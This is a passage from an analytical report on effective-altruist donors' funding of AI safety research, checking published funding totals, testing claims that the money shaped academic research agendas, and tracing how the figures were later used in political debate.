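Spending is harder to measure because the Future of Life Institute reported $379 million in expenses for 2022, more than twenty times the amount in any neighbouring year. Staff pay accounted for about $2 million. The institute still said it had an endowment in 2024, although its balance sheet showed total assets of $1.8 million at the end of 2023. Its *Audited Financial Statements* list money due from "related parties", and its tax filings for 2023 and 2024 show that a related organisation paid its president,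 Max Tegmark. Most of the $379 million was probably a transfer to related bodies that now hold the endowment. If so, it was an expense for tax purposes, but nobody had yet spent it on research or lobbying.

The Future of Life Institute's expenses in years other than 2022 are more informative. It spent $49.8 million in 2021, 2023 and 2024 combined, and $46.2 million in 2025, of which it says $26.7 million was for grants. Its spending in those four years came to about $96 million, or a seventh of the $665 million.

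Counting actual spending instead of the gift's value reduces Weiss-Blatt's December 2024 total from $1.6 billion to a little under $1 billion, plus whatever the institute spent on its ordinary work in 2022. Counting only Open Philanthropy's AI programme, instead of all three categories, brings it to roughly $650 million. The donors are still important after these corrections. The $665 million gift was certainly news, because an endowment gives an organisation security and influence before it spends the money, but it should have been listed separately as money available for future work.

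Weiss-Blatt's 2024 review attributes the whole $1.6 billion to "the Effective Altruism movement", but about two-fifths of that total is Buterin's gift. Buterin had given to causes that effective altruists favour, but it is doubtful that he belongs to the movement. The gift also has little to do with universities. The institute credited a $25 million grants programme to Buterin and the Shiba Inu community, which is less than 4% of the gift's original value, and not all of that was for academics. Adding the gift to the first half billion reduces the share of Georgetown, Berkeley and Stanford from a quarter of the total to about 11%, without changing the amount they received.

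### Money counted twice, or never paid

Funders in this field often give to one another, so the same money can easily be counted more than once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn. Adding together Tallinn's donation, the Initiative's grant and the fund's own grants could turn that $2 million into $6 million.

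The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funders in Weiss-Blatt's first total, is a more relevant case. The fund's managers wrote in its December 2021 payout report that they had applied to larger institutional funders, had received two large grants at the end of that year, and expected to rely mainly on such funders from then on. If that money came from another funder on the map, the total counts it twice. But the fund has given away less than $35 million in its whole history, so even a complete overlap would account for no more than 7% of the half billion.

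Merging the funders' databases can also count the same grant twice. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list a $1,721,079 grant to the University of Maryland, because Open Philanthropy recommended it and Good Ventures paid it. Weiss-Blatt appears to have removed most such duplicates, since her first total is not far larger than the four funders' known spending.

The Future of Life Institute's accounts could mislead anyone compiling a later map in the same way. The institute reported $21.1 million in contributions for 2024, but says that only $85,000 came from individual and new donors and that it covered its budget gap from the endowment. Most of the $21.1 million was therefore probably Buterin's money returning from the related bodies. A map that included his original gift and then added each year's contributions would count that money twice.

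The totals may include money that was promised but never paid, chiefly by the FTX Future Fund, which announced about $20 million in AI grants before it collapsed and did not pay all of them. If the half billion includes all of those grants and none was paid, the error is about 4%. Weiss-Blatt seems to have distinguished planned funding from payments. Her 2024 review gives $4.3 million as Open Philanthropy's support for Rational Animations, another YouTube channel, and mentions separately that Bankman-Fried had "planned to add" $400,000. It is unclear whether she took the same care with every Future Fund grant.

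These overlaps and unpaid grants come to tens of millions of dollars at most, while including global catastrophic risks and Buterin's gift added about a billion to the total.

### A directory without amounts

People in the AI safety field published their own map, AISafety.world, in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It is a directory where newcomers can find an employer, a course or a group to join. Each entry gives an organisation's name, a category such as advocacy, and a sentence or so about what it does. The Existential Risk Observatory, for instance, is listed as a group that informs public debate, and Evitable as a nonprofit founded by David Krueger to organise the public around the harms of AI. The map shows no funding amounts and draws no lines from donors to recipients.

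An organisation belongs in this directory because of its subject, whether it is funded by Open Philanthropy, a government or its founder, or has no money at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, worked on AI risk with money that its founder says was his own. Counting the entries shows how large the field has become, but not how many organisations have the same donor.

Weiss-Blatt's own figures come closer to measuring control when they give a donor's share of a recipient's budget. She put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funds at more than 90%, and a centre that depends on one funder for nearly all its income has good reason to keep that funder happy. CSET was in a similar position. But losing $74,132 would have little effect on the University of Minnesota, and MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group received only $30,000 through the Berkeley charity. A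 diagram that simply draws a line from donor to recipient shows all four in the same way.

Even a large share of the budget doesn't show how the funder uses its position. Evidence of control would include conditions in a grant agreement, a seat on the board, a say in appointments or a project that changed after the donor objected. For example, the Future of Life Institute says on its finance page that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who has sat on its board since it began. Buterin gave far more but, according to the institute, has no formal or informal role in its decisions, so ranking the two by amount would put them in the wrong order of influence.

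The word "ecosystem" is also less damning than it can sound in Weiss-Blatt's articles. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly book chapter by Campos and Schiff, uses it in its subtitle for the same group of donors and organisations. Funders trying to build a field usually want its members to know one another and work together, whether the subject is AI safety or malaria.

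### Weiss-Blatt's reasons and the funders' answers

Weiss-Blatt, who studies communication and wrote a book on the press's turn against technology companies, openly argues that inflated fears of AI lead to bad laws. Her main example was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of large models liable for catastrophic harm, and she welcomed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto. She also argues that journalists should be sceptical of both utopian and apocalyptic claims about AI. She wrote that following the money revealed a "top-down movement" funded by a few billionaires and presented to the public as something broader.

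Weiss-Blatt's declared opinions go well beyond doubt about the evidence. In *Publications*, she records telling Ars Technica that the power-seeking in this debate came from "AI doomers" and not from AI systems. She also lists a 2024 report on AI "technopanic" that she wrote with Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes new technologies. These opinions don't make her sums wrong, and she had earlier criticised the technology companies' allies for failing to disclose who paid them. But her opinions help explain why she combined the categories under one hostile label and why each revision made the total larger.

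She gave a deeper reason in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, where she argued that the movement's founders had planned from the start to use global poverty to attract people and then move them on to existential risk. She drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and on years of posts in which effective altruists discussed their public image. In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. The same year the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety charities, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

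Those posts show that influential people preferred to lead with malaria nets, but not that the founders planned to deceive donors. Several of the people she quotes were members who objected to the practice, and she also cites a 2019 guide that told organisers to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. The spending doesn't fit well with the idea that poverty was only bait. Open Philanthropy had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more than $4 billion by late 2025, and its AI programme accounted for about 11% of that. Even the $780 million that Weiss-Blatt counted across all three categories would be less than a fifth of the total.

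Critics of the movement have used her total to ask what else the money could have bought. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective altruism, estimated that half a billion dollars spent on malaria could have saved 100,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. This is a fair challenge to people who claim to compare causes by their results, but it holds only if the donors would have given the same money to malaria and if the $101.9 million for a security think tank counts as money spent on fear of extinction.

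The funders have mostly answered narrower points. Aaron Gertler replied to the Post's similar total that it covered eight years of grants and that little of it went to students. Both points apply equally to anyone who reads Weiss-Blatt's half billion as a campaign budget. Her figure covers four funders and the Post's covered one, so the two totals don't confirm each other. The Open Philanthropy staff member who described the catastrophic-risk team was addressing effective altruists and people close to them, many of whom thought they could infer the organisation's views from its grants. The staff member replied that it turns down most of what it sees, for many reasons, and that a rejection doesn't reveal which one applied. A map of grants doesn't record rejections, so it can't show whether the researchers a funder turned down held different opinions from those it funded. Anyone arguing that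 the funders selected for belief would need that evidence.

Weiss-Blatt's broadest claim about the donors has lasted the longest. In an article about the White House adviser David Sacks, who had cited her research, Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate is defensible if it includes money set aside as well as money given, values Buterin's tokens at their original price, and counts the two catastrophic-risk categories as AI. It is several hundred million dollars too high as an estimate of money spent on AI risk by the end of 2024.

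## Was the charge in Wired right that this money drives the AI research agenda?

Weiss-Blatt added up what the donors had given, but the total doesn't show how the money affected research. A year earlier, on 30 November 2022, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had written in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems. She was right that donors close to the movement were paying for university research groups and campus recruitment. But she gave no evidence that the money had changed what anyone studied, and safety research has remained a small part of the work at the main AI conferences. The money may well have affected who entered AI safety and which problems they chose, but the studies published so far do not measure this.

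### Checking the essay

Most of Gebru's essay is about companies. She listed seven wealthy backers of efforts to prevent an AI apocalypse, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and wrote that their money had shaped the field's priorities in ways that harmed marginalised groups. Her main example was OpenAI, to which Musk, Thiel and others committed $1 billion in 2015. Five years later OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. Other companies then raced to build larger ones.

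Gebru tied OpenAI to effective altruism by noting that Musk and Thiel had spoken at the movement's conferences and that Musk had called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. She left out better evidence, Open Philanthropy's 2017 promise of $30 million to OpenAI. Effective altruists disagree about the grant's effect. Campos and Schiff describe critics who think it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI, and defenders who reply that OpenAI would have raised the money slightly earlier or from someone else. The grant equalled 3% of the sum the founders had announced, which supports the defenders' view. Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board may have mattered more than the money, but nobody can measure its effect.

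Gebru used four systems to illustrate the race. Two came from Meta and Stability AI, and she linked neither company to an effective altruist donor. Her case is stronger for Anthropic, which she wrote had raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. She was right about who supplied most of the money, but only $124 million of it came in 2021. The rest came in 2022, in a round that Bankman-Fried led. These were investments in a company, so they are weak evidence of what shapes the priorities of university researchers.

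Gebru wrote that effective altruists were founding and funding "research groups in elite universities", without naming a group or giving a sum. Grant records support this claim. By then Open Philanthropy had funded a centre and individual researchers at Berkeley, Percy Liang's work at Stanford and the policy centre at Georgetown. She also wrote that the movement used "community building grants" to recruit students, and that its campus chapters were developing courses on AI safety at universities such as Stanford. The Washington Post confirmed much of this the following summer, and Gabriel Mukobi's plan for the Stanford group had already described the recruiting in detail.

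Gebru's most specific example of money reaching researchers was a workshop on AI safety at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The FTX Future Fund was sponsoring it, and the organisers advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, more than she had seen in any academic discipline. Awards of that size are a good reason to submit a paper, but the winners may not have changed their research, because someone with a suitable paper nearly finished could enter it with a new introduction.

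From these facts Gebru concluded that "research priorities follow the funding". She named no professor who had switched subjects and cited no count of papers before and after the grants. An opinion essay can reasonably start from a premise, but whether funding sets priorities was the question she needed to answer. Gebru did have direct experience of an institution suppressing research. In 2021 she and several colleagues published a paper on the dangers of large language models, which she says led Google to fire her and her co-author Margaret Mitchell. A donor who gives a professor three years of money has less power than an employer, since the professor keeps the job when the grant ends.

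### The replies on the EA Forum

A user copied the essay to the EA Forum and proposed a database of "misinformation" about effective altruism in large news outlets. The post drew three comments. One commenter thought the database would waste time and probably be embarrassing, since careful readers would not be swayed by articles he considered obviously made in bad faith. The original poster replied that journalists picked on the movement because nothing stopped them.

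The remaining commenter took Gebru's argument more seriously. He accepted her earlier research on how existing AI systems harm marginalised communities, and said he would not miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use. But he thought she was wrong that investors' financial interests had captured safety research. He suggested that effective altruists could best disprove this by working on the problems she had raised, such as AI's energy use and the treatment of workers who prepare its data.

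His defence addresses only part of the charge, because Gebru blamed the donors' ideology as well as their investments. A donor with no shares in any AI company could still steer researchers towards studying human extinction and away from studying discrimination. The commenters did not dispute any facts in the essay or offer evidence about what the funded researchers had been studying.

### What else Wired published

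Wired's reporters covered the open letters about AI risk in 2023, but the magazine's best-known later article on effective altruism was another essay, "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (March 2024) by Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford. Wenar wrote mainly about aid to poor countries. He argued that effective altruists are overconfident, counting the lives a charity saves and paying too little attention to the harm aid can do, and he connected this overconfidence with Bankman-Fried's fraud.

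Wenar's criticism bears on how far to trust the movement's calculations, but he did not investigate grants for AI research, even though his own university had received several. Gebru based her argument on facts that were already public, not on new reporting. Neither Wired essay was an investigation of university funding, as the Post's and Politico's articles were.

### What would count as an agenda effect?

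An agenda effect is a change in what researchers study that would not have happened without the money. Effective altruists apply the same test to their own giving. Campos and Schiff illustrate it with Alice, a researcher with a grant. The grant's impact is how much further her line of work advanced than it would have without her. If ten other teams were pursuing the same idea, that impact may be close to zero, however good her papers are.

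The grant's effect on a single researcher's agenda is S₁ − S₀, where S₁ is the amount of safety research she does with the grant and S₀ is the amount she would have done without it. S₁ can be measured from her publications, but S₀ can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from people in similar circumstances who did not get the money.

Money could produce more funded safety research in four ways, and only some of them involve an agenda effect:

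| Route | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The donor pays people who already held the view | Grantees published on the subject at much the same rate before the grant |
| Redirection | An established researcher takes up a new subject | Grantees' subjects shift after the grant, while those of similar researchers without one do not |
| Relabelling | The work stays the same and its description changes | "Safety" appears in titles and proposals, but the methods, data and references barely change |
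| Recruitment | New students enter the field | Funded students had other offers or plans, and the positions would not otherwise have existed |

Gebru's phrase about following the funding most directly suggests redirection. Recruitment can have a larger effect over time, because a doctoral student may work on the same problems for decades. Selection may not change any one professor's views, but a professor who receives money to do more of what she already believed in can hire more people than a rival who doesn't, so the field can shift even if nobody changes their mind.

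Because "AI safety" has no settled meaning, relabelled research is easy to mistake for research that has changed direction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes a project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Gebru's research on biased facial recognition would count, though they point out that the definition fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. Engineers had worried about robustness long before a well-known 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought it under the safety label. Roytburg and Miller list it as one of five problems from that agenda in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

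The acknowledgements in published papers can't show which route applied. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used them to compare government and philanthropic funding of research on CRISPR gene editing. It reports that foundations concentrated on particular developments of the technology, while government agencies spread their money more widely. But a paper may list several funders, and the acknowledgements don't show what each of them changed. To find out, *Funding CRISPR* suggests examining how projects spent the money and interviewing researchers, administrators and foundations.

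### A professor of robustness

The answer depends heavily on what is compared, as a hypothetical example shows. A computer science professor publishes ten papers a year, six of them on robustness, and never mentions AI safety. She then receives $330,000 over three years for "AI safety research", the amount Open Philanthropy gave Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Over the next three years she publishes twelve papers a year, and her abstracts start to mention AI safety, partly because her funder and new students use the term.

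| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her papers that mention "AI safety" | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Her papers on robustness | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Robustness papers by similar professors without a grant | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The professor's grant may have caused one extra paper a year, though a keyword search finds five new safety papers a year. Reading the papers would show that she was already doing this work and that her output on robustness rose by only two papers a year. Similar professors without a grant also published one more paper a year, perhaps because chatbots had made the subject popular, and subtracting their increase from hers leaves one.

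Even that paper may not show that the money changed the research agenda. A grant of $110,000 a year might pay for one doctoral student. If that student would otherwise have worked on something else in a computer-vision laboratory, the donor has recruited someone to robustness research. But if the student would have studied robustness under the same professor on a federal grant, the donor's grant had no effect.

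The choice of comparison group could also bias the estimate. The best group would be applicants whom the donor narrowly rejected, but Open Philanthropy doesn't publish its rejections. Rejected applicants might also have shifted towards robustness while writing their proposals, or found money from another safety donor. In either case their papers would reflect some of the donors' influence, and subtracting them would make the effect look too small. The estimate would be too large if the donor picked professors whose output was already rising.

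The FTX collapse offers a better test, because the exchange's bankruptcy was unrelated to the quality of the research that the Future Fund had promised to support. An investigator could compare what researchers published after receiving their grants with what others published after losing theirs. If those who lost their grants kept working on the same subjects, the money had probably gone to interests they already had. Some people certainly changed course, including the Cambridge doctoral student who left when his funding didn't arrive, but one departure can't show how the rest would behave.

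The best evidence on how far money can change what established scientists study comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists responded when the agency offered money for particular topics. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change topics even slightly. He also found that targeted programmes might still be worth the cost, because they appeared to attract more productive scientists. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a plain-language account of the research, he wrote that he knew of no grants intended simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

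If switching topics is as expensive in computer science as in biomedicine, the few hundred thousand dollars that Open Philanthropy typically gave a professor would rarely have been enough to start a new research programme. Most of these grants would have paid people to continue or slightly extend work they already valued. But switching is probably cheaper in AI, because a machine-learning group can often start on a new question with the computers it has, while a biomedical laboratory may depend on equipment, materials and staff suited to one kind of experiment. Myers's result therefore makes it less likely that small grants caused large changes in research direction, but does not rule it out.

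Some of Open Philanthropy's spending was more likely to change the research agenda because it created places to work. Georgetown's policy centre would probably have been much smaller without the donor, if it had existed at all. The 2023 call for tests of AI agents may also have had some effect. Winners may already have planned such tests, but the call gave professors choosing between two ideas a reason to pick the one on the donor's list.

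### What academic studies found

Shazeda Ahmed, the Princeton researcher whom the Post had quoted, and four colleagues published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the online journal First Monday in 2024. They studied how people in AI safety develop and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

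Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, in which recruiting and research reinforced each other. They opened with an imagined undergraduate who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models at a company and follows safety research on web forums. This is recruitment in the table's terms. The student wants to do good before any donor is involved, and the community gives her a subject, colleagues and a career. Gebru's claim that influence begins on campus fits this account well.

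The study can't show how much of this depended on donors. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately described only one community in detail, so they had no comparison with fields such as AI ethics or climate science, which also have conferences, mentors and shared assumptions. They did observe that the community was "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved. That suggests it did not depend on that one donor, though Open Philanthropy was still paying many of its bills. Ahmed was also working on a companion project about how people in AI alignment do their jobs, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where she gave a talk on both. Direct observation of that kind could show whether funders' wishes influence which problems researchers choose.

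Ahmed's article came out in a special issue whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, made a stronger claim. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast about the issue, Justin Hendrix quoted them as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appeared to set the limits of what computer scientists can publish. They were criticizing the power of the industry as a whole, so their view only indirectly supports a charge against effective altruist donors.

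The review by Campos and Schiff comes closest to endorsing Gebru's charge, though only for AI safety. They say the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is hard to overstate, and that it let the organisation express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. They say it funded a range of things, including training, fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations.

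Their history also includes evidence that the ideas came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had developed many of the field's central concepts, including alignment, when there were still few donors. From about 2015, a different group gained influence, who thought that AI would advance more gradually and that researchers could learn by experimenting on existing systems. Karnofsky belonged to that group, and his organisation's grants supported it. So the donors may have helped decide which kind of safety research prospered, even if they invented none of it. Campos and Schiff give a historical account and did not test it against what would have happened without the grants.

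They also note that some parts of the field have only a few dozen people working in them, or fewer. A $300,000 grant could change the direction of a subject that small, but in computer vision it would have little effect outside the funded laboratory. A single donor could therefore dominate alignment research without having much influence on AI as a whole.

A study that Roytburg and Miller presented at a 2026 conference gives a rough idea of that difference in size. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, with incomplete data for 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked whether the matching papers belonged to either field. Of the 6,442 that did, Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as a mixture.

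Papers with any safety content therefore made up about 3.4% of the total. The search would miss safety papers that used other words, and it excluded preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. But even if the true share were three times as high, about 90% of papers would be about something else. Safety donors were probably not driving the agenda of AI research as a whole, since so little of the published work was about their subject.

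Gebru could reply that these counts leave out part of what she was attacking. She included OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models in "AI safety" because both companies claimed to be building advanced AI for humanity's benefit, and papers on making models larger wouldn't be counted as safety research. That reply is fair for the early investors in those companies, but it doesn't support the claim about universities, where the grants mostly paid for research on robustness, alignment, tests of AI systems and policy.

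The study also gives little support to the idea that safety displaced ethics. There were slightly more papers on ethics than on safety, although two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the ethics count. The combined total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Both grants and public interest in AI grew over those years, so the increase alone doesn't show which was responsible.

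Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in whether the two fields work together. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The separation is real, but less sharp than it looks from these figures. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected authors still lay on 52.9% of the routes. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

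The pair did not measure funding. They suggested that separate funding streams help keep the fields apart, and they cited Gebru's essay for the argument that worry about distant risks takes talent, money and attention away from present harms. They declined to judge that argument, so their citing the essay does not mean their results confirm it.

### What researchers say the money did

Researchers' own accounts are most useful on the questions of relabelling and recruitment. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, collects several of them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer disclosed this in the article, which is often critical of the donor's field.

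Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe described the influence of money in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models under other names, and some adopted the newer term as eager students arrived looking for supervisors. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote. They were joking, but they describe researchers relabelling their work and recruiting students, with both donors' money and students' enthusiasm playing a part. Some established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods, which also suggests that part of the new agenda was old work under a different name.

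Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed funders more directly. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. His centre got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, so he had little to gain from criticising grantmakers. But he favours other approaches to safety, and his explanation doesn't separate the grantmakers' influence from Anthropic's. Anthropic's researchers could have made the subject fashionable without any grants. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own work on the subject, so companies could also reduce interest in it.

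Other accounts suggest that the money did not strongly influence universities. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority in 2016, so years of grants had not persuaded most professors to take alignment seriously. Saphra compared their suspicion to meeting someone who wants to recruit you to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says there is no shortage of students. Interest grew as powerful chatbots made the subject hard to ignore, though earlier grants had paid for teachers, courses and student groups that were already in place.

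Paul Edwards at Stanford publicly rejected his donor's main fear, and Dewey Murdick at Georgetown publicly welcomed the freedom his grant gave him. Their remarks are evidence against crude control by funders. But someone who depends on a funder has reason to stress their independence, and few people can say reliably what they would have studied without the grant. The same caution applies to critics who are sure that a colleague's interests followed the money.

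The money may also have moved safety research out of universities. Transformer described a growing network of nonprofits where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without joining a university. One training programme, MATS, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier. Donors to such programmes can draw students into safety research without changing any professor's agenda. That fits the sample of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2024 and 2025, in which more than half the money went to nonprofits and other outside groups.

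### The comparison with technology companies

Technology companies have paid for far more academic AI research than effective altruist donors have. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, searching their websites and CVs for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received such money. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

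Abdalla and Abdalla argued that companies can shape research through their funding choices, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone, because professors adjust their proposals to suit funders. Their data show which professors had financial ties to the companies, but not whether those professors changed their subjects. The companies had not clearly sought out ethicists either, since 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding could be determined had received company money, the same 58% share as among ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla recognised that the companies' general interest in AI might explain their result.

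The evidence that companies influence their own employees is more direct. Abdalla and Abdalla cited leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to strike a positive tone in research on sensitive subjects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers by policy, communications and legal staff affected which projects people were willing to begin. An employer can stop a paper before anyone outside the company reads it, a power Open Philanthropy did not have over a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

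Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied company funding on a larger scale in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

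Company-funded papers may have drawn more citations because companies chose strong laboratories, gave them better computers or funded fashionable subjects, so the higher counts don't prove that the money changed anyone's research. The paper also put nonprofit and public money in one category, which would group an Open Philanthropy grant with one from the National Science Foundation. The same method could be used to count papers that thank Open Philanthropy separately, and comparing them with the same professors' earlier work would be a good start on testing Gebru's claim.

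Even clear proof that companies change academic research wouldn't settle whether these donors do, because companies have other means of influence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) emphasises that the companies whose products need scientific study also generate and control the necessary data. A researcher who wants to study a social network or a commercial chatbot may need its owner's cooperation, whoever pays her salary. Open Philanthropy couldn't withhold anything comparable. Companies also want favourable findings about their products, while the donors' money mostly encouraged people to look for danger in such products.

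Despite that difference, the donors could still do harm. A funder who expects danger may attract researchers who find it too easily. Transformer quoted a group of researchers who compared claims that AI systems are "scheming" with past claims that apes had learned language. They worried that a small, close-knit set of safety researchers would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Such misreadings would distort the findings, a separate problem from influencing the choice of subject, and could happen among volunteers as well as grantees. One dominant donor in a small field may also have more influence than several rival companies have in a large one.

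Long relationships between a donor and a university are weak evidence of capture, because they are common in science. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) covered 926,124 American grants to or from science organisations between 2010 and 2019, worth $208 billion, and found that ties between funders and recipients tend to grow more entrenched over time. Repeated grants to Berkeley and Georgetown fit that pattern. They may create dependence, but researchers would need to show how it affected the choice of work.

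Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco shows what would be strong evidence of a funder's influence on research. Litigation made tobacco companies' internal documents public, which showed that lawyers, rather than scientists, often chose which research to fund. The lawyers turned down proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They paid for basic research on cancer and for studies of other possible causes, such as keeping birds as pets. The rejected proposals revealed more about the companies' effect on science than any list of grants could have. Open Philanthropy has published most of its grants, but not the proposals it rejected or the drafts its staff asked applicants to change.

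## What happened to the claims, the funders and the grantees afterwards?

After 2023, senators, a White House adviser and partisan writers used the funding figures mainly to argue about regulation. Few of them asked what academics were studying, and the debate no longer covered most of the university grants. Open Philanthropy handed its student-group programme to another organisation and changed its name, giving practical reasons for both.

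### Errors in the retelling

The New American made the largest mistake. Politico had written that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million, but The New American reported the grant as $5.2 billion, probably because of a typo. Even two years later, Open Philanthropy put its total giving since its founding at only "more than $4 billion."

The New American also changed the alleged motive, opening with an accusation that "deep-pocketed companies" were paying to spread fear for their own profits. Deborah Raji had told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the leading AI firms, which is a claim about effects, not motives. Open Philanthropy isn't a company, and Bordelon hadn't shown that anyone made a grant for profit.

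Fortune's newsletter, published four days after Politico's article, changed the claims in ways that are harder to notice. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", while the passage she quoted from Politico described only a "powerful influence network". Politico had said that the fellows in three senators' offices worked on AI or biosecurity, and she reduced this to AI "or a closely related issue". She also left out the funder's reply that Horizon was a separate organisation, which even the New American had printed.

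Neither The New American nor Lazzaro's account included Georgetown's $97 million, the largest sum in Politico's article. The New American mentioned Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) only as a place where fellows worked, and Lazzaro's account named no university.

### A footnote in four Senate letters

On 1 July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission and the departments of Commerce and Transportation. All four letters cite Bordelon's October article in a footnote. Cruz asked which outsiders had helped the agencies carry out President Biden's executive order on AI and requested answers by 15 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024). Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding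 Biden AI staff* (2024) publicized the letters more widely a week later.

In his letter to the NSF (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz relied on Politico for "reasonable concerns" that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their funders. He then cited a March 2024 New York Post article, with a headline about the movement "Secretly Placing Followers" in the White House, and wrote that Moskovitz was paying "the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. This account left out Horizon, which ran the fellowship. In the next sentence Cruz blamed "large AI technology companies", which describes neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy.

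Cruz took his concerns from people who wanted more regulation, though he wanted less. The main critics in Politico's reporting had feared that Congress would neglect discrimination by automated systems, but Cruz called algorithmic discrimination an "alarmist phrase" that officials used to justify the policing of software.

His complaint about records was stronger, and it is valid whoever the donors are. Agencies don't have to tell the government's personnel office when they borrow staff from outside organisations, so Congress can't easily find out how many there are or who pays for them.

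The NSF could also have told Cruz about its joint programme with Open Philanthropy, which directly linked the donor to university research, but he asked only about staff. By Cruz's own figures, the NSF had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 borrowed positions, so it expected to pay at least part of their cost. That fits badly with his suggestion that agencies were getting outside talent "at no cost".

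Cruz sent more letters that year. In September he sent RAND five requests about its federal contracts, including any on misinformation, and its part in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He later asked the Justice Department to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) gives his grounds as the centre's British leadership and its dealings with American officials. He cited neither the press coverage nor the centre's donors. He also complained that the centre listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, roughly the issues that critics quoted by Politico had wanted safety groups to discuss.

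### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

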